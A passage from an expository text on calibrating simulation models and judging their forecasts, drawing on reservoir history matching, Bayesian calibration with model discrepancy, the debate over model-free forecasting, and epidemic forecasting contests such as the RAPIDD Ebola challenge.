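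Tavassoli, Carter and King (2005), in *An analysis of history matching errors*, describe a simple reservoir of this kind, with layers of good and poor sand broken by a fault. The three unknowns are the fault's throw (how far the layers on one side have slipped relative to the other) and the permeability of each type of sand (how easily fluid flows through it). Tavassoli and colleagues varied one unknown at a time and kept the other two fixed.

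Very different values can fit because the rock is layered. Oil crosses the fault most easily where good sand touches good sand. As the throw increases, a good layer loses contact with its continuation on the other side and may later meet a different good layer. A plot of the fitting error against the throw can therefore have several separate valleys. Models from two valleys may give similar production for three years but different production afterwards, because the oil and water take different routes.

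In a sloppy model, the good fits typically lie along one long valley, and a forecast that hardly changes along it is safe. If the good fits lie in separate valleys, the forecasts can differ from one valley to another. The variance formula doesn't reveal this difference, because a forecaster normally calculates C from the curvature around a single best fit. If that fit lies in a narrow valley, the formula gives a small variance even when it is the wrong valley.

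With a correct simulator and perfect data, the true parameters would fit exactly, but a search may not find them. Suppose the true throw is 10 feet, but the fit worsens so quickly on either side that 9.5 and 10.5 feet both fit worse than 35 feet, the best of a wide range of values that fit fairly well. A search that tries 9.5 and 10.5 but not 10 will choose 35, although 10.5 might give a much better forecast. In *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models*, Tabassum Tinni found that a moderately bad match sometimes led to a good forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached.

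A finer search is practical for three parameters but not for many more. Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev (2020), in *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning*, used a stored collection of 159,661 runs of a reservoir model with the same three unknowns, which is as dense as a grid with about 54 values for each parameter. The same density for the growth-factor model's 48 parameters would need about 10⁸³ runs. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues also trained a smooth statistical approximation on a small number of runs, and found the oil production rate in month 36 particularly hard to approximate. Vollert and colleagues also found a rugged surface in the coral model, where searches from different starting points ended at many separate peaks in the likelihood, with similarly good fits but widely differing parameter values.

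The length of the record also matters. Tinni's forecasts were generally good when water broke through to the producing well during the matched period in both the true and fitted reservoirs. Production data from before breakthrough may be of little use for predicting when the water will arrive, much as case counts from before an epidemic's peak are of little use for predicting its final size.

### Comparing every set that fits

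A forecaster can check whether uncertainty in her parameters affects the quantity she needs to forecast. She runs the model forward with every parameter set that fits the past data acceptably and compares the resulting forecasts of that quantity. Gutenkunst and colleagues consider a forecast from the best-fitting set alone to be of little value.

She first has to decide what counts as acceptable. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues use history matching, which discards parameter sets that fit badly instead of looking for the best one. For each set, they divide the distance between the simulator's output and the observation by a standard deviation that allows for measurement error, the simulator's inaccuracy and any error from approximating the simulator. They discard the set if the result exceeds 3. If the town reports 500 cases in a week and this standard deviation is 50, any set that gives between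 350 and 650 cases passes that week's comparison. If no set remains, the simulator needs improvement.

A forecaster who has a likelihood can instead keep every parameter set whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The highest and lowest forecasts from these sets give an approximate 95 per cent interval for the expected outcome. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* describes a less computationally intensive version, which varies the parameters two at a time and combines the resulting prediction intervals. With either method, she should start her search from many different places, since a search confined to one region may miss parameter sets that fit well but give different forecasts.

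Whether a forecast is reliable can depend on what is being forecast. With the town's three sets, the forecaster could publish next week's number with some confidence, but she could say only that the final size might be anywhere from 29,000 to 47,000. To narrow that range, she would need new data or a reason to think one set more probable than another.

Close agreement means that parameter uncertainty does little harm to the forecast, but the model may still be wrong. Grabowski and colleagues' shortened protein chain would have passed this test. JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) similarly warns that fitting an inaccurate simulator to large amounts of field data from real reservoirs can make forecasts look too certain. The forecaster can catch some of these errors by adding models with different structures to the comparison, such as an SEIR model and a growth curve alongside the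 SIR model.

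## Posterior uncertainty, outside knowledge and model error

If the town's forecaster searches for the best fit, she will get only one of her three SIR parameter sets, perhaps because one late report made its error slightly smaller. Her forecast won't show that the other two sets fit her data about as well.

A posterior predictive forecast uses all three sets and weights each by its posterior probability:

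p(outcome | data) = Σ p(outcome | set) × p(set | data)

With equal weights, the mean final size is 77 per cent and the range is 58 to 94 per cent. If each set is equally likely to be right, the root mean squared error of this mean is 15 percentage points. The error would be 24 points if she always used the five-day set and 22 points if she always used the 20-day set. The ten-day set is close to the mean, so its error is only slightly larger and also rounds to 15 points, but using it alone would not show the range.

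Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Suppose local doctors follow 25 patients and find an average infectious period of ten days. If the period varies among patients with a standard deviation of five days, the average has a standard error of one day. The counts fix early growth at 0.1 per day, so an infectious period within one standard error of the average, or nine to eleven days, gives an R0 between 1.9 and 2.1. The forecast final size is then about 80 per cent, with a range of 77 to 82.

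### When the prior determines the forecast

Without the doctors' measurement, the equal weights come entirely from the prior, because the counts have the same likelihood under all three sets. If the forecaster had given the five-, ten- and 20-day sets prior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the mean final size would be 68 per cent. Reversing those probabilities would raise it to 86 per cent.

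She can't avoid this by choosing a flat prior, because a prior that is flat for one quantity is not flat for another. Suppose she considers every infectious period between five and 20 days equally probable. The median is 12.5 days, which implies a final size of 85 per cent. A colleague might instead treat every recovery rate between 0.05 and 0.2 per day as equally probable, which covers the same infectious periods but has a median of eight days and implies a final size of 73 per cent. Both could describe their priors as uninformative. The forecaster should therefore repeat her forecast with several reasonable priors and report how much it changes.

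Priors also affect comparisons between models. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the prior for its parameters:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

The Bayes factors in the flood and coral studies are ratios of marginal likelihoods, which average the likelihood over the prior. This penalises a parameter if much of its prior range fits the data badly. Suppose a modeller adds a parameter with a flat prior from 0 to 10, and the data then confine it to about 4 ± 0.5. The marginal likelihood is the best-fitting likelihood multiplied by about √(2π) × 0.5/10, or 0.125. To be worth including, the parameter must make the data about eight times as probable at the best fit. If the prior ran from 0 to 100, the parameter would have to make the data about 80 times as probable, although the posterior would hardly change.

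This penalty does not apply to parameters that the data cannot determine. If the model fits equally well over a parameter's whole prior range, the average likelihood over that range equals the maximum. So a modeller could add a parameter that has no effect on the early counts but a large effect on the final size, and the marginal likelihood would not change. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicted the data already collected, and the forecast may depend on different parameters.

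### Calibrating a simulator without a likelihood

All these calculations need a likelihood, which is rarely available for an agent-based model. The model gives different weekly counts each time it runs, and calculating the probability of the observed counts would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of infections that could produce them.

Approximate Bayesian computation replaces this calculation with repeated simulation. The forecaster draws parameter values from the prior, runs the model and compares its output with the data. She keeps the values if the two are close enough and discards them if not, repeating this until she has enough values to approximate the posterior. If many values fit, she keeps them in proportion to their prior probabilities, so the method would leave the town's three sets with their original weights.

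The modeler has to choose how closely a run must match the data to be kept. If she is too strict, she will discard nearly every run, but if she is too lenient, she will keep parameter values that fit badly and, in the extreme case, get the prior back. The number of runs needed also rises quickly with the number of parameters. If an acceptable run requires each parameter to lie in a particular tenth of its range, one draw in 10,000 will succeed with four parameters, but only one in a billion with nine.

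Researchers in Chicago faced this problem with CityCOVID, an agent-based model in which 2.7 million agents move among 1.2 million homes, workplaces, schools and other places. *Bayesian Calibration of Stochastic Agent Based Model via Random Forest* (Robertson, Safta and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier calibration that used a version of approximate Bayesian computation made more efficient by gradually concentrating draws where earlier ones fitted well. Although it varied only nine parameters, the calibration took just over 32,000 runs and 420,000 processor-core hours on a supercomputer, or about 13 core hours per run.

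Robertson and colleagues replaced most of this work with a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. They reduced the nine parameters to the four that most affected hospital admissions and deaths, ran CityCOVID at 700 combinations of their values, and averaged 50 runs of each. They then trained a random forest to predict the averaged curves from the four parameters. The forest was fast enough for a standard Bayesian search, which they used to calibrate the model to citywide hospital and death figures from March to June 2020.

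The researchers report better predictive performance with less computation than the earlier calibration. But training the surrogate takes 35,000 runs (700 combinations with 50 runs each), slightly more than the earlier calibration used. The saving comes only after training, when each further calibration takes little computation.

A surrogate calibration returns a posterior, so it should also keep every parameter combination that fits, weighted by the prior. Here, though, the posterior is probably too narrow. The researchers chose the prior ranges partly by comparing earlier runs with the same Chicago data, so those data count twice. They also fitted seven-day averages as though each day's error were independent, although neighbouring averages share six of their seven days. Finally, they averaged 50 runs, which removes most of the variation due to chance, but the Chicago data come from a single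 epidemic and still contain that variation.

The surrogate can also be a simpler version of the simulator. Cumming and Goldstein (2010), in *Bayes Linear Uncertainty Analysis for Oil Reservoirs Based on Multiscale Computer Experiments*, studied a model of the Gullfaks oil field in the North Sea. The model had about 83,000 grid cells and six unknown inputs, and each run took between 1.5 and three hours. Making the vertical grid ten times coarser cut this to one or two minutes, so they could run the coarse model 1,000 times. They used the results as prior knowledge about the full model, which they then needed to run only a few times. A forecaster can also use a simple model to find out where a detailed one is worth running.

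A third approach does without a prior. Bai, Balch and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models*, propose finding the eligibility set, which contains every parameter value whose simulated output has the same distribution as the real output. With limited data they relax this to:

eligible values = {θ : d(simulated distribution at θ, observed distribution) ≤ η}

Here d is a measure of distance between distributions, such as the largest gap between their cumulative curves. The forecaster chooses η so that a sample from the true distribution lies within η of that distribution with 95 per cent probability. The set then contains the true parameter value with at least 95 per cent probability, however many other values it contains. For a single output with 100 independent observations, η is about 0.14 if she can run the simulator as often as she likes. For complicated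 outputs, Bai and colleagues use a neural network to extract important features, then test each feature and correct for the number of tests. They applied this method to a simulated stock market with many trading agents.

For the town, this approach would keep all three parameter sets and forecast a final size from 58 to 94 per cent, without giving a mean or saying which sizes are more likely. It would also have little data, because the town has had only one outbreak, whereas a market provides many days of trading. A test based on one outbreak can reject a parameter value only if such an outbreak would be very unusual under that value.

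Bai and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. With many parameters, a forecaster can check whether a particular value is eligible but can't check every value. They suggest searching directly for the highest and lowest forecasts among the eligible values. They also assume that the simulator can reproduce reality at some parameter value. If it can't, enough data will rule out every value, which shows that the simulator is wrong, as in history matching. A Bayesian posterior doesn't show this, because its probabilities sum to one even if every parameter value fits badly.

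### Does added detail widen the forecast?

Some models have no calibration data, so their users take every parameter from outside sources. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, examined how the output of such models changes as modellers add detail. They gave each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, ran each model with many random combinations of values, and measured the spread of its output by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

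They also measured two kinds of complexity. The first is the number of influential parameters, those responsible for more than 5 per cent of the output's variance, including through interactions with other parameters. The second is the order of interaction needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. It is 1 if the parameters' effects add up, 2 if pairs of parameters also matter in combination, and so on. Both differ from the effective number of parameters in a fitted model, which depends on the data.

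Interactions matter because percentage errors build up in products, as in Alonso's example, but partly cancel in sums. If ten independent inputs of equal size each have a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent, the coefficient of variation is 32 per cent for their product and 3 per cent for their sum.

Puy and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than two million artificial models, which they built by randomly combining 13 types of curve. The output generally became more uncertain as they added parameters and allowed all of them to interact, but not necessarily when they limited the interactions. Uncertainty also rose when they kept the number of parameters at 15 and added only interactions.

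They then examined models from three fields. One model tracks radioactive material from a waste store through a surrounding buffer and the rock beyond it to people's drinking water. The number of influential parameters rose from one at the store to two at the buffer, five at the rock and six at the drinking water. Uncertainty also increased at every stage, most sharply between the buffer and the rock. The researchers concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the eventual dose to people.

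In a model of irrigation, the main uncertainty was which equation to use to estimate how much water a reference crop loses to the air. About 50 are available, and estimates from two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. Letting the computer choose between those two at random raised the number of influential parameters for total water use only from five to six, but it made the output much more uncertain than using either equation alone. A modeller who picks one equation gets a narrower forecast by ignoring the possibility that the other is right.

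The third case was a series of SIR models of COVID-19. The simplest included waning immunity, the second added vaccination, and the third added different vaccination strategies. The order of interaction needed rose from two to three and then to at least four for most groups in the third model. But the first two models had almost identical output variance, and only the third was clearly more uncertain, mainly late in the simulation.

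These results concern the spread of a model's output, not its accuracy. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because replacing a fixed value with an uncertain one raises the output's variance, on average across the values a modeller might have chosen. The simpler model may therefore be too confident. For example, an SIR model without vaccination treats it as certain that nobody gets vaccinated, so its output leaves out the real uncertainty about vaccines. Puy and colleagues recommend modelling responsibly rather than always choosing the simplest model.

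The results also depend on drawing each parameter independently. Calibration makes errors in different parameters offset each other, so a detailed model that gives a very wide forecast before calibration may give a fairly narrow one afterwards, at least for the quantity used to calibrate it.

### Model discrepancy

A narrow forecast from a calibrated model can still be wrong, because no parameter value makes the model's equations exactly right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, added a term for this model discrepancy, which is the gap between reality and the model's output at its best parameter values:

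z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation under conditions x, such as the count in a particular week, η is the model's output with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy is an unknown curve. Its prior is usually a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves and favours those with similar values at nearby points. The forecaster estimates θ and δ together, then adds the estimated discrepancy to the model's forecast. In O'Hagan's summary, the resulting predictions include the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and are intended to correct for the model's inadequacy. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

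Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, showed what can happen without this term, using the example of a simple machine that turns effort, x, into work. Without friction, the machine would do 0.65 units of work for each unit of effort, but friction reduces its output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). The model omits friction and predicts θx, a straight line through zero. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives the slope of the best-fitting line as 0.5658, well below the true efficiency of 0.65.

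More data make this problem worse. Suppose the forecaster measures the work done at efforts spread evenly between 0 and 4, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she fits the straight line without a discrepancy term, her 95 per cent interval for the efficiency will typically be:

| Measurements | Interval for the efficiency |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
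| 10,000 | 0.562 to 0.570 |

Only the first interval contains 0.65. The extra measurements reduce the random error but not the error from ignoring friction, so the intervals narrow around the wrong value. The fitted line is still off by no more than about 0.1 within the range of the data. But at an effort of 10 it predicts 5.66 units of work, while the machine does only 4.33. With 10,000 measurements, the interval for that prediction runs from 5.62 to 5.70.

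Other simulations gave similar results. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) reports that uncertainty bands shrank as data accumulated, until they no longer covered the gap between a wrong model and the data. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified model of blood flow to data from a fuller model. The estimate of the vessels' resistance became more biased as the effect missing from the simplified model grew stronger. Adding a discrepancy term gave reasonable intervals throughout.

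The discrepancy term usually makes parameter estimates less precise, as it should. In an example from *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), it widened the interval for the strength of gravity enough to include the real value. But it does not necessarily make the best estimate correct. In the simple machine, reducing the efficiency by 0.1 and adding 0.1x to the discrepancy leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data alone cannot separate efficiency from discrepancy. If the forecaster knew that friction has almost no effect when effort is small, she could estimate the efficiency from the slope near zero. However, *Physical Parameter Calibration* notes that such knowledge about the slope of the discrepancy is hard to obtain.

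This problem affects forecasts less than parameter estimates. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the real system's response. A forecaster who only wants to predict points close to her data doesn't need to know how much of a curve comes from the model and how much from the discrepancy.

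The town's forecaster, however, needs to predict later weeks. Suppose her model's week-ten figure is 100 cases too low, and the discrepancy has a correlation of 0.6 from one week to the next. She should add 60 cases to the forecast for week 11 but only 13 to the forecast for week 14. By then, her forecast is almost the same as the uncorrected model's, although the discrepancy term still widens her interval. A correction estimated from weekly cases also cannot be transferred to hospital admissions, even if the same model predicts both. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* places the error inside the model to try to remove this limitation.

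Detailed models need a discrepancy term too. Goh, Bingham and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction and Computer Model Calibration Using Outputs From Multi-fidelity Simulators*, treat a detailed model as a simple one plus a discrepancy, and reality as the detailed model plus another:

reality = simple model + (detailed model − simple model) + (reality − detailed model)

A forecaster can estimate the first difference from computer runs alone, but she needs observations to estimate the second. With only ten weekly totals, she may be unable to tell whether a remaining misfit comes from a badly chosen parameter, a missing process or late reports.

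### Forecasting without a mechanistic model

A forecaster who does not trust any set of equations can forecast from past patterns alone. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* (Mason, Berrington de Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds the past stretches of a series most similar to its last few values and averages what happened next, giving more weight to the closest matches. The ecologist George Sugihara helped develop the method. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), his team reported that it had predicted the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method, though a single year's run is weak evidence.

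In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) generated data from models of animal populations, fitted the same models to those data by Bayesian calibration, and found that simple methods without a mechanism forecast better than the fitted models. If this were generally true, even a simulation with correct rules could be a poor choice for forecasting.

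But *The Forecast Trap* (2022) explains that, under a proper scoring rule, no probability forecast has a better expected score than one made from the true model with known parameters. The true model's worse performance must therefore have come from estimating its parameters or from the way the researchers made and scored the forecasts.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, blamed the estimation. They re-examined the simplest of Perretti and colleagues' four models, the logistic map:

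N(t+1) = r N(t) (1 − N(t)/K)

Here N is the population, r is its growth rate and K limits its size. When r is 3.7, the population is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting size soon become large. If K is 1, populations that start at 0.30 and 0.31 reach about 0.74 and 0.40 after eight steps. The simulated data also included observation errors of about 20 per cent and slight random variation in growth.

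Chaos makes the correct growth rate fit a long series poorly. After enough steps, a simulated population with exactly the right r is unrelated to the observed one. If both vary around the same mean with variance σ², the average squared difference between them is 2σ², compared with only σ² for a model that stays at the mean. Fitting all 50 observations from one starting point therefore gives a value of r that is too low and produces a stable population. It also overestimates observation error, because the remaining variation is counted as error.

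Hartig and Dormann split the 50 observations into ten segments of five and let each segment have its own starting population. This kept the simulated population close enough to the data for the correct growth rate to fit well. Their estimates of r were almost unbiased, and their short-term forecasts were nearly as good as those made with the true parameters and better than the published results of the model-free methods. Using ten starting values instead of one added nine parameters, so the original failure did not come from having too many parameters.

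Hartig and Dormann's reply is convincing for the logistic map, but it does not test the other three models. They expected the same fix to work for those models because the problem probably had the same cause. They did not rerun the model-free methods on their own data. They also gave the fitting program the true amount of random variation in growth and started each forecast from the true population size, neither of which a real forecaster would know.

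At long horizons, even forecasts made with the true parameters had about 1.4 times the error of a constant forecast at the mean, because each followed a single simulated path. Averaging many paths from slightly different starting populations gives a long-horizon forecast close to the mean, with about the same error as the constant forecast. A posterior predictive forecast does this averaging automatically.

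A model with the correct equations can forecast worse than a method with no equations if its calibration fails, and examining the equations closely will not reveal the failure. This finding still holds after the exchange, but it is narrower than the claim in Perretti and colleagues' title. The exchange also does not show that mechanistic models usually forecast better. None of the 14 forecasting models in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* was consistently best on outbreaks simulated with Covasim. Mechanistic models did beat a standard autoregressive model in *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*.

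A small mechanistic model can also predict real data more accurately than a larger statistical one. *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012) discusses a model by Reilly and Zeringue in which lynx numbers depend on their prey. The model's forecasts were more accurate than the fitted values of a standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters, even though the statistical model was fitted to the entire series. Similar statistical models fitted to only the first 80 years gave forecasts for the next 34 that quickly settled near the mean and missed the population cycles.

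Mason and colleagues warn that model-free forecasting by matching past patterns takes a lot of data and works poorly when a series has a strong trend, because the present then resembles nothing in the past. The town has ten weeks of rising counts and no earlier outbreak to match them with. *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) proposes a compromise that keeps the equations the forecaster trusts and replaces the others with patterns learned from data, but the learned part still needs enough data.

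Keeping a mechanistic model lets the forecaster test her calibration on artificial data. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* recommends checking whether a fitted model can reproduce the observed data, then simulating from it to estimate its forecast uncertainty. The town's forecaster could choose some parameter values, simulate 14 weeks of an outbreak, calibrate the model to the first ten and forecast the last four. By repeating this with many values, she would learn how often her intervals contain the outcome when the model is exactly right. With real data, they will probably contain it less often.

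## Forecasting contests in epidemics

A forecaster who compares several models may calibrate her favourite more carefully than the others. In a forecasting contest, each team chooses and calibrates its own model, and all the teams forecast the same outcomes before knowing the results. Some organisers use real outbreaks, while others simulate them, which lets them control how much data the teams receive and how noisy it is.

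### The RAPIDD Ebola challenge

From September to December 2015, eight teams from universities and American government agencies forecast four simulated Ebola outbreaks. After the West African epidemic, a research programme led by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran the contest, which Viboud, Sun and colleagues describe in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*. The organisers generated the outbreaks with an agent-based model of Liberia that represents individual households, treatment units and burial teams.

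For outbreak 1, the teams received fairly accurate counts and a list of individual patients. The data were scarcer and noisier in outbreaks 2 and 3. In outbreak 4, the teams also had little information about control measures, and those measures failed to stop the epidemic. On five dates in each outbreak, the teams forecast the number of new cases in each of the next four weeks. They knew that a published agent-based model had produced the data, but not which control measures it would include or when they would start.

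| Team | Model | Parameters | Place, weekly cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health department | SEIR with a drifting reproduction number | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Imperial College London | Reproduction number estimated from recent cases | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| CDC and NIH | SEIR with three levels of transmission risk | 7 | 3 |
| Virginia Tech | Agent-based model | 6 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| Toronto | Exponential growth with a decay term | 3 | 4 to 6 |
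| McMaster | Alternated between two models | More than 10, and 27 | 4 to 6 |
| London School of Hygiene | SEIR with randomly varying transmission | 8 | 7 |
| Arizona State | Logistic curve | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy was unrelated to the number of parameters. Viboud and colleagues write that two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, although they list those three models as having six, two and seven. Either way, at least one two-parameter model was among the three most accurate, and another was the least accurate.

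The next table gives average percentage errors for the weekly forecasts. The organisers added the autoregression, which uses the last three values, as a benchmark after the contest. They also calculated a Bayesian ensemble, an average of the teams' forecasts that gives more weight to teams whose earlier forecasts were more accurate. The best team may differ from column to column.

| Forecast | Outbreak 1 | Outbreak 2 | Outbreak 3 | Outbreak 4 | All |
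|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Best team | 10% | 27% | 36% | 15% | 30% |
| Autoregression | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |
| Bayesian ensemble | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |

The autoregression did badly overall mainly because it failed in outbreak 3. In outbreak 2 it had a lower error than both the median team and the ensemble. The ensemble beat every team overall, but at least one team beat it in outbreaks 2 and 3.

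Arizona State and Imperial used their two parameters very differently. Arizona State fitted a logistic curve, dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K), to every week since the outbreak began. This curve assumes that early growth is exponential and that the decline in new cases mirrors the rise. After the contest, the team added the exponent p of the generalised logistic model, which allows early growth to be slower than exponential. Its forecasts improved significantly, evidently because the extra parameter reduced bias more than it increased variance.

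Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues (2018), in *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence*, describe Imperial's method. It calculates the expected number of new cases on day t as:

expected cases = R × Σ I(t − s) ω(s)

Here I(t − s) is the number of new cases s days earlier, and R is the current reproduction number. The weight ω(s) is the probability that symptoms appear in a newly infected person s days after they appeared in the person who infected them. The team took these weights from the patient list or from research on the West African epidemic, so it had to estimate only R and the level of cases before the fitting period.

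The Imperial team fitted only the last two, three or four weeks of data. A longer period reduces variance but adds bias if transmission has changed during it. The team chose the period by judgement, after reading the organisers' situation reports. In outbreaks 1 to 3, 11 of its 15 choices gave a better forecast than the period that most closely fitted past cases. In outbreak 4, the closest-fitting period was the best choice three times out of five.

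The US health department's team also fitted only a recent part of each outbreak, which suggests that recent data mattered more than the number of parameters, though two teams are weak evidence. Teams that studied the patient data and situation reports also did better, perhaps only because they put more time into the contest.

Researchers later calibrated the model that had generated the outbreaks to its own noisy data, without knowing the true parameter values or the noise. Its forecasts had an average error of 24 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the Bayesian ensemble and 30 per cent for the best team. Using the correct rules therefore gave only a modest advantage when the parameters had to be estimated from noisy data.

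Viboud and colleagues do not treat this result as an upper bound on accuracy. They had the advantage of working after the contest and knowing the model's geographical structure, but they did not use the situation reports or the graphs of combined forecasts that the teams had received. Their error reflects their choices in fitting the model as well as the noise. In outbreak 4, noise created a false downturn around the fourth forecast date, and neither the teams' models nor the generating model predicted that cases would keep rising.

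The teams had more trouble with longer-range questions. Their forecasts of final size were off by 260 to 800 per cent at the first date, but by only 10 to 20 per cent at the second, just before the peak. Every outbreak began with a reproduction number of 1.5 to 1.6, yet the teams' first estimates ranged from 1.0 to 2.7.

Most teams were also overconfident. Their 50 per cent intervals contained the outcome only 39 per cent of the time on average. Arizona State and Toronto, whose models had two and three parameters, gave the narrowest intervals, averaging about 10 per cent of the forecast in width. A model with few parameters can produce intervals this narrow when they leave out model discrepancy.

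The organisers also asked for forecasts by county, and only Virginia Tech's agent-based model supplied them consistently. *Using data-driven agent-based models for forecasting emerging infectious diseases* describes this model, which combines several sources of data on the disease and on social behaviour. Too few teams submitted county forecasts for a comparison, so the contest shows that the model could produce local forecasts but not that they were better than simple ones. Its forecasts of national cases ranked in the middle, even though another agent-based model had generated the data, but one entry is too little evidence to judge agent-based models in general.

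### Fourteen models and 324 simulated outbreaks

Four outbreaks are too few to rank models reliably. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, July 2026) used Covasim to simulate 324 outbreaks in a population of one million. The outbreaks combine 81 diseases with four patterns of mobility. The diseases differ in four parameters, including the probability of severe illness, each set to half, the same as or double its usual value.

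Every 20 days, they fitted 14 models to the hospital numbers so far and forecast the number of patients 7 and 14 days ahead. The table shows seven of the models. The percentage errors exclude the worst 5 per cent of each model's forecasts. The ranks use the weighted interval score and run from 0 (best possible) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days | Rank, 7 days | Rank, 14 days |
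|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 17% | 39% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| SEIR with mobility data | 21% | 41% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA | 32% | 135% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Average of the past week | 55% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Regression on 20 past days, with shrinkage | 47% | 312% | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Regression on 20 past days | 76% | 545% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A three-parameter exponential had the lowest percentage error at both horizons. Its equation is h = a e^(b(t−c)), where h is the number of patients and t is the day. One parameter is redundant, because a change in c can exactly offset a change in a. The model ranked poorly on the interval score because its intervals were sometimes far too wide. The redundant parameter may have contributed to the wide intervals, since it makes the usual calculation of parameter uncertainty unstable.

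The vector autoregression forecasts hospital numbers, new infections and mobility together from the past values of all three. It had the best average rank on three of four measures, and the exponential model narrowly beat it on the fourth, squared error at 14 days. Its average percentage error at 14 days was 110 per cent. A model that is usually close can rank well even if it is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. The vector autoregression also had daily infection and mobility data without delays or errors, which few real forecasters have. Its accuracy fell when the researchers delayed both series or added noise to the infection counts.

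Both regressions forecast from the previous 20 days. Shrinking the coefficients in one of them reduced the error from 76 to 47 per cent at 7 days and from 545 to 312 per cent at 14 days, but the 14-day forecast was still useless.

All the compartmental models ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while all the autoregressive models ranked worse. A compartmental model can predict that an outbreak will slow as fewer people remain susceptible. An autoregression extends recent patterns and uses its own forecasts as input for later ones, so its errors can build up.

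Béchade and colleagues also tested four versions of SIRH, a compartmental model that adds a group of hospital patients to the SIR model. They estimated the transmission rate and the hospital admission rate in every version. The versions differed in whether they fixed the average infectious period at eight days and the average hospital stay at 18 days, Covasim's usual values. The last two columns show errors on real COVID-19 data from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States in 2020.

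| Values fixed | Parameters estimated | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 27% | 50% | 27% | 48% |
| Infectious period | 3 | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| Hospital stay | 3 | 24% | 47% | 25% | 53% |
| Neither | 4 | 33% | 54% | 21% | 48% |

The researchers concluded that knowing more about the disease did not seem to improve accuracy, but the table suggests that the effect depends on which value is fixed. In the simulations, fixing the hospital stay at 18 days always reduced the percentage error, and fixing the infectious period at eight days always increased it. This is probably because the simulated diseases all had the same recovery time in hospital, about 18 days, but eight days was often wrong because people without symptoms recovered in half or twice the usual time in two thirds of the outbreaks.

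With the real data, fixing the hospital stay made the forecasts worse in all four comparisons, probably because real patients' average stay was not 18 days.

The exponential model also lost its lead on the real data. Its error was 22 per cent at 7 days and 49 per cent at 14, compared with 26 and 38 per cent for the average of the past week. Of the 14 models, only the SIRH model with just the infectious period fixed beat that average at 14 days. None of the models was agent-based, so the study shows how well fairly simple models predict the output of a detailed simulator, but not whether a detailed simulator would have predicted it better.

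### Contests on real outbreaks

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a challenge to forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, across the Americas from September 2014 to February 2015. According to *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* (2018), 38 participants reached the final evaluation. Simpler models appeared to do better over the six months than those with details such as demography and transport, but this conclusion is based on "cursory analyses", in the paper's words.

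The summary attributes the simpler models' advantage to biased reporting. If a country reports one case in five, a statistical model fitted to reported cases automatically includes that fraction, while a simulation of true infections needs a separate estimate of it. However, accuracy correlated most strongly with the use of information about mosquitoes, local populations and the similar disease dengue, so outside knowledge still seems to have helped. The comparison covers simpler and more complex models in general and does not isolate agent-based ones.

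The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provided a much larger test. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. It scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead by dividing each model's weighted interval score by that of a baseline that repeats the latest count, adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

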